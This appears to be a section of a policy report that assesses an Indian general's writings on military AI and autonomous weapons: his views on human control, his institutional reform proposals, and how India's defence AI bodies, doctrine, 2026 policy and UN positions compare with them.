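
### Machines and the power to kill

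Campaigners also object on principle to letting a machine decide who dies. They cite the Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war under which "the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience" protect people in cases no treaty covers. Panwar replies in the 2024 chapter that the clause doesn't apply, because a human always chooses the target or group of targets. He thinks the phrase "killer robot" wrongly treats a machine as a person.

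This reply is only as strong as the idea of group select. The commander chose "tanks in this area" and may never have known that a particular tank, or the people in it, existed. The dispute is about whether choosing the group amounts to choosing that tank and those people.

Panwar later proposes banning fully autonomous weapons that target people, an exception his reply can't explain. If a human always makes the real choice, it is hard to see why it should matter whether the target is a person or a tank, since hitting a tank also kills its crew. A better reason for the exception is that people are much harder than tanks for a machine to classify, and a person's right to protection can change in a moment.

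The exception brings him closer to those he was arguing against. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and limiting the rest. By 2023 many governments were converging on a "two-tier" approach, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). Such an approach generally bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the others, as Panwar's later model does. He ended the 2022 chapter hoping for a binding international instrument, which goes further than the voluntary commitments that India favours, according to IDSA's *India and the Global LAWS Debates*.

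### The UN talks in 2026

No such instrument exists. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus. On 4 September 2026 its expert group agreed on the elements of a possible instrument but did not settle its legal nature, according to a UN transcript. At the review conference that November, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). The conference agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The 128 countries involved will keep talking until 2028, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026).

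## What did he want India's armed forces to change, and what has happened since?

In the second part of his 2018 monograph, Panwar argued that India's armed forces were badly organised to acquire AI. He wanted to change who led the work, who staffed it and who controlled the laboratories. India has since created a ministerial council on defence AI, an agency to run projects and a policy covering all three services. There is little public sign that staffing or control of the laboratories has changed, and no source credits Panwar with any of the changes that did happen.

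### What he thought was wrong

Panwar's first piece of evidence was the Ministry of Defence's 2018 technology roadmap, which tells manufacturers what equipment the forces expect to need. It listed 221 items and never mentioned AI or robotics. The omission is striking because the ministry set up a task force on military AI the same year. It doesn't prove that nobody was working on AI or robotics, since a surveillance system can contain AI without the label, and the government's military research agency, the Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), already had a Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics.

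He also blamed DRDO itself. He thought it was slow, and it did not answer to the services that would have to use its products in combat. If a laboratory delivered late, the army could complain but could not replace the people in charge.

His third complaint was that the army's own officers ran technical projects without specialist training, on postings of three years or less. If the officer in charge changes every three years, a two-year project starting at a random point in that cycle has a two-in-three chance of losing its leader before it ends, and a five-year project is certain to lose at least one. Each successor has to learn the work and may want something different from it.

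Panwar had experienced this system himself, spending only two years as head of a department at MCTE. His data concentrator, however, began as an army-sponsored university project and then went to a state-owned manufacturer. It is reasonable to guess that he wanted that arrangement to become normal.

### What he proposed

The monograph's main remedies were these:

- write doctrine first
- make the Corps of Signals and MCTE the lead agency for AI
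- set up innovation centres at universities
- give projects to offices run by specialists, who stay until the project ends
- start with pilot projects lasting two to five years
- eventually place DRDO's laboratories under the services

Panwar wanted the first measures completed within two years, which meant by about the middle of 2020.

Doctrine is a force's agreed account of how it intends to fight. The case for writing it first is that engineers need to know how a commander will use a system before they can design it well. But nobody in 2018 had much experience of fighting with AI, so early doctrine would have been partly guesswork. Pilot projects could have corrected it if someone had been willing to rewrite it afterwards.

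Keeping specialists in place would hurt their chances of promotion. Panwar rose through a series of commands. An officer who spent five years on one piece of software would miss some of those commands, so the army would probably need a separate route to promotion, or its best engineers would avoid the job.

Panwar's choice of lead agency needs the most caution, because he proposed his own corps and the college he had commanded. He argued that computer science is the corps's field, which is a fair point, since signals officers study computing at MCTE and run the networks on which military AI would depend. But tank crews, gunners and infantry would also use AI, and the corps may not be the best judge of what they need from it. The navy and air force also have their own technical branches.

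### The task force and the bodies that followed

Panwar cannot have prompted the ministry's task force, because it began work in February 2018, some months before the monograph appeared. Its head was N. Chandrasekaran, chairman of Tata Sons, the holding company of one of India's largest business groups. According to the *Primer on Artificial Intelligence for Armed Forces* (2020), the task force studied the state of AI in India and suggested uses in aviation, naval and land systems, and in cyber, nuclear and biological warfare. The primer is by Headquarters Integrated Defence Staff (HQ IDS), which does joint planning for the army, navy and air force.

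India then set up two permanent bodies in 2019, according to Digital Watch's *India deploys AI to modernise its military operations*. The Defence AI Council, chaired by the defence minister, sets direction. The Defence AI Project Agency, under the ministry's secretary for defence production, carries out projects. CENJOWS (2026), a New Delhi think tank that studies joint warfare, puts the budget for AI projects at ₹100 crore (one billion rupees, or a little over $10 million) a year. This is a small sum to divide among three services and the state-owned arms manufacturers.

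These bodies gave AI the high-level attention that the 2018 roadmap lacked, but a minister and a senior official run them, whereas Panwar wanted technical officers in charge of the work. Vice Admiral R. Hari Kumar, then head of the joint staff, came closer to Panwar's view when he wrote in his foreword to the primer that the armed forces themselves had to steer the adoption of AI.

The primer also contains the clearest sign of Panwar's work in an official Indian document. A footnote cites page 36 of his monograph to support a statement that the leading powers treat AI as a matter of national strategy and invest billions of dollars in it. So the joint staff had the monograph less than two years after it came out, but citing it for a fact about other countries is no evidence that they took up his advice on India.

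By his two-year deadline, India had the council, the agency and a joint working group on AI, but little AI in service. HQ IDS wrote in the primer that "substantive induction" of the technology had "yet to be achieved".

### Doctrine came later

The joint staff approached doctrine in nearly the opposite order from Panwar's. Hari Kumar promised a joint doctrine on AI only "once sufficient traction is built". Until then, the primer was meant to teach officers the basics.

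A year later, Bommakanti's *AI in the Indian Armed Services* (2021) found that the individual services' doctrines and their joint doctrine contained a limited view of AI or none. It also found that the services were nevertheless already using AI in some form. Practice had therefore moved ahead of doctrine, which Panwar had hoped to avoid.

The forces have since written doctrine on related subjects. DRDO's *Newspaper Clippings* (2025) includes a Times of India headline from August 2025 announcing joint doctrines for cyberspace and amphibious operations, and Aiyengar quotes a joint doctrine on multi-domain operations from the same year. The joint doctrine on AI that Hari Kumar promised has not appeared publicly. The AI policy reported in March 2026 may serve some of the same purposes, but a policy usually sets priorities and limits rather than giving commanders guidance on how to fight, as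 a doctrine does.

### Who does the work now

MCTE did acquire a role in AI. Oneindia's *Human-Machine Teaming* describes MCTE's AI Centre of Excellence and the Defence AI Council as leading research and development. This is the closest match between Panwar's proposals and later events, but it is only partial, because a centre of excellence need not have authority over anyone else's projects. The centre's founding date is also unclear, so the plan for it may be older than the monograph.

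Other organisations have taken on work that Panwar might have given to the college. In February 2026 the army set up a separate AI laboratory with the Indian company CoRover, based on CoRover's BharatGPT platform, according to Mondaq's *Defence Dispatch March 2026* (2026). In October, HQ IDS signed a memorandum of understanding with Sarvam, also an Indian company. A walled-off division of Sarvam will design, build and deploy AI for operations, training and decision support in all three services, according to IANS's *Defence Ministry arm, Sarvam sign pact for tri-service AI projects* (2026). The services will share the same underlying models, and lessons from one service's projects are supposed to feed into the next. Sarvam announced the agreement, which is an early step and has yet to produce results.

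Hiring a company partly solves the problem of short postings, because Sarvam's engineers can stay with a project when the officers supervising it change. But the officers still have to decide what to ask for and judge whether it works, and a newcomer without technical training may have to rely on the supplier's opinion of its own product. Panwar's specialists would have kept that technical knowledge inside the forces. There is no public evidence that the services have created project offices of the kind he wanted or lengthened technical postings.

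Universities have a less definite role in the new arrangements than he proposed. Gowri (2026) reports that the joint staff worked with DRDO, industry and academia on a new technology roadmap, and that the defence procurement rules, as revised in April 2024, explicitly cover projects whose main product is an AI output. Both developments address the gap that Panwar found in the 2018 roadmap, but neither creates a network of innovation centres on campuses.

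His most radical proposal, to move DRDO's laboratories under the services, has apparently made no progress, and DRDO remains central to military AI work. Indian Masterminds, a news site, credits DRDO's Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics with leading more than 75 AI initiatives. According to Mondaq, a parliamentary committee has confirmed that DRDO and state-owned defence companies are researching LAWS.

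The often-cited figure of 75 is uncertain because sources disagree about what it counts. Indian Masterminds describes it as the number of initiatives led by one DRDO centre, Mondaq as the number of active projects across the services, and CENJOWS as the number of products the project agency has to deliver. These can't all be the same thing, and the number probably comes from a single list that later writers described in different ways. None of the three says how long the projects last or how many have reached troops, so it is impossible to tell whether they resemble Panwar's two-to-five-year pilots.

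### What India told the United Nations

In 2025 India set out its position on military AI for the UN Secretary-General. India's *UNSG Submission* supports "appropriate" regulation, as long as the rules apply to uses of AI and not to the technology or its components. India warned against stigmatising the technology and supported the view that AI could help armies comply with humanitarian law. It also called human judgement and oversight essential.

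Much of this resembles Panwar's position. His risk model is also meant to regulate uses, and he too thinks AI can be compatible with the law of war. But many governments hold similar views, and the submission doesn't mention him, so the resemblance is poor evidence of influence. By 2023 Panwar wanted to prohibit three kinds of autonomous weapon, whereas the submission proposes no prohibitions.

India also told the UN that it was developing a framework to evaluate whether defence AI is trustworthy, based on five principles: reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. According to IANS's *India developing safeguards for AI use in defence through framework for evaluation* (2026), Kamaljeet Sehrawat, a member of India's parliament, told the General Assembly's disarmament committee in October 2026 that India "has developed" the framework. As India described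 it in 2025, the framework applies the same five principles to every system. Panwar would test more dangerous systems more strictly, which seems a better way to handle systems as different as a maintenance program and an armed drone.

### The 2026 policy

HQ IDS also drew up the AI policy for the three services. No public copy has turned up. The main account is Pubby's (2026) report for The Economic Times, *Killer robots, drone swarms, cyberwarfare*, which is available only as a copy on another website. Pubby writes that the policy "formally embraces" LAWS and treats them as a key military capability, along with drone swarms, AI-powered cyber operations and software that predicts events on the battlefield. It also calls for close work with industry and universities, and for the forces to keep "meaningful human oversight".

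Bose gives this account some support in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*, a review of an HQ IDS policy paper that appears to be the same document. Bose, a research intern at the consultancy Security Risks Asia, praises the paper's attention to human oversight, accountability and humanitarian law. But he finds few details about timetables, budgets or ways to measure progress, and wants a fuller discussion of the legal problems of autonomous weapons. If he is right, the policy leaves out much of what Panwar tried to supply in his monograph, namely who should do what and by when.

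The acceptance of LAWS is in line with Panwar's opposition to a general ban. The published accounts don't make clear what the joint staff meant by "meaningful human oversight". Group select would satisfy the phrase if all the oversight can come before launch. If the phrase means that someone watches the weapon and can step in, Panwar's later doubts about supervision are an argument against relying on such oversight.

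### Two other generals

Lieutenant General A. B. Shivane, another retired officer, is much more pessimistic about control. In *The Future of Warfare*, Shivane (2026) argues that a swarm coordinates itself in milliseconds, so a person overseeing fifty drones understands their actions only afterwards. He adds that when such an attack kills civilians, the programmer, the officer, the politician and the manufacturer can each blame someone else. He concludes that meaningful human control is becoming "functionally impossible", but he also wants to keep a human in the loop, and these positions are hard to reconcile for the swarms he describes.

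Panwar can answer part of this, because group select puts the important decision before the launch, where Shivane's argument about speed doesn't apply. But the argument does imply that a mistake in the commander's choice or the software's recognition of targets will probably take effect before anyone can correct it.

The two men agree more about India's institutions. Shivane thinks the country's challenge is cultural and institutional as well as technological, and Panwar made roughly the same point when he wrote about DRDO and short postings.

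Aiyengar shares Panwar's confidence in the Corps of Signals. Panwar wanted the corps to lead the development of AI, but Aiyengar wants it to have combat-arm status, which would give it authority over cyber and electronic attacks and put its officers where tactical decisions are made. Aiyengar also asks for specialised training and career paths that combine computing, cyber operations, electronic warfare and command. Although he is an advocate for the corps, this second request suggests that the army had not solved the staffing problem Panwar described eight years earlier.
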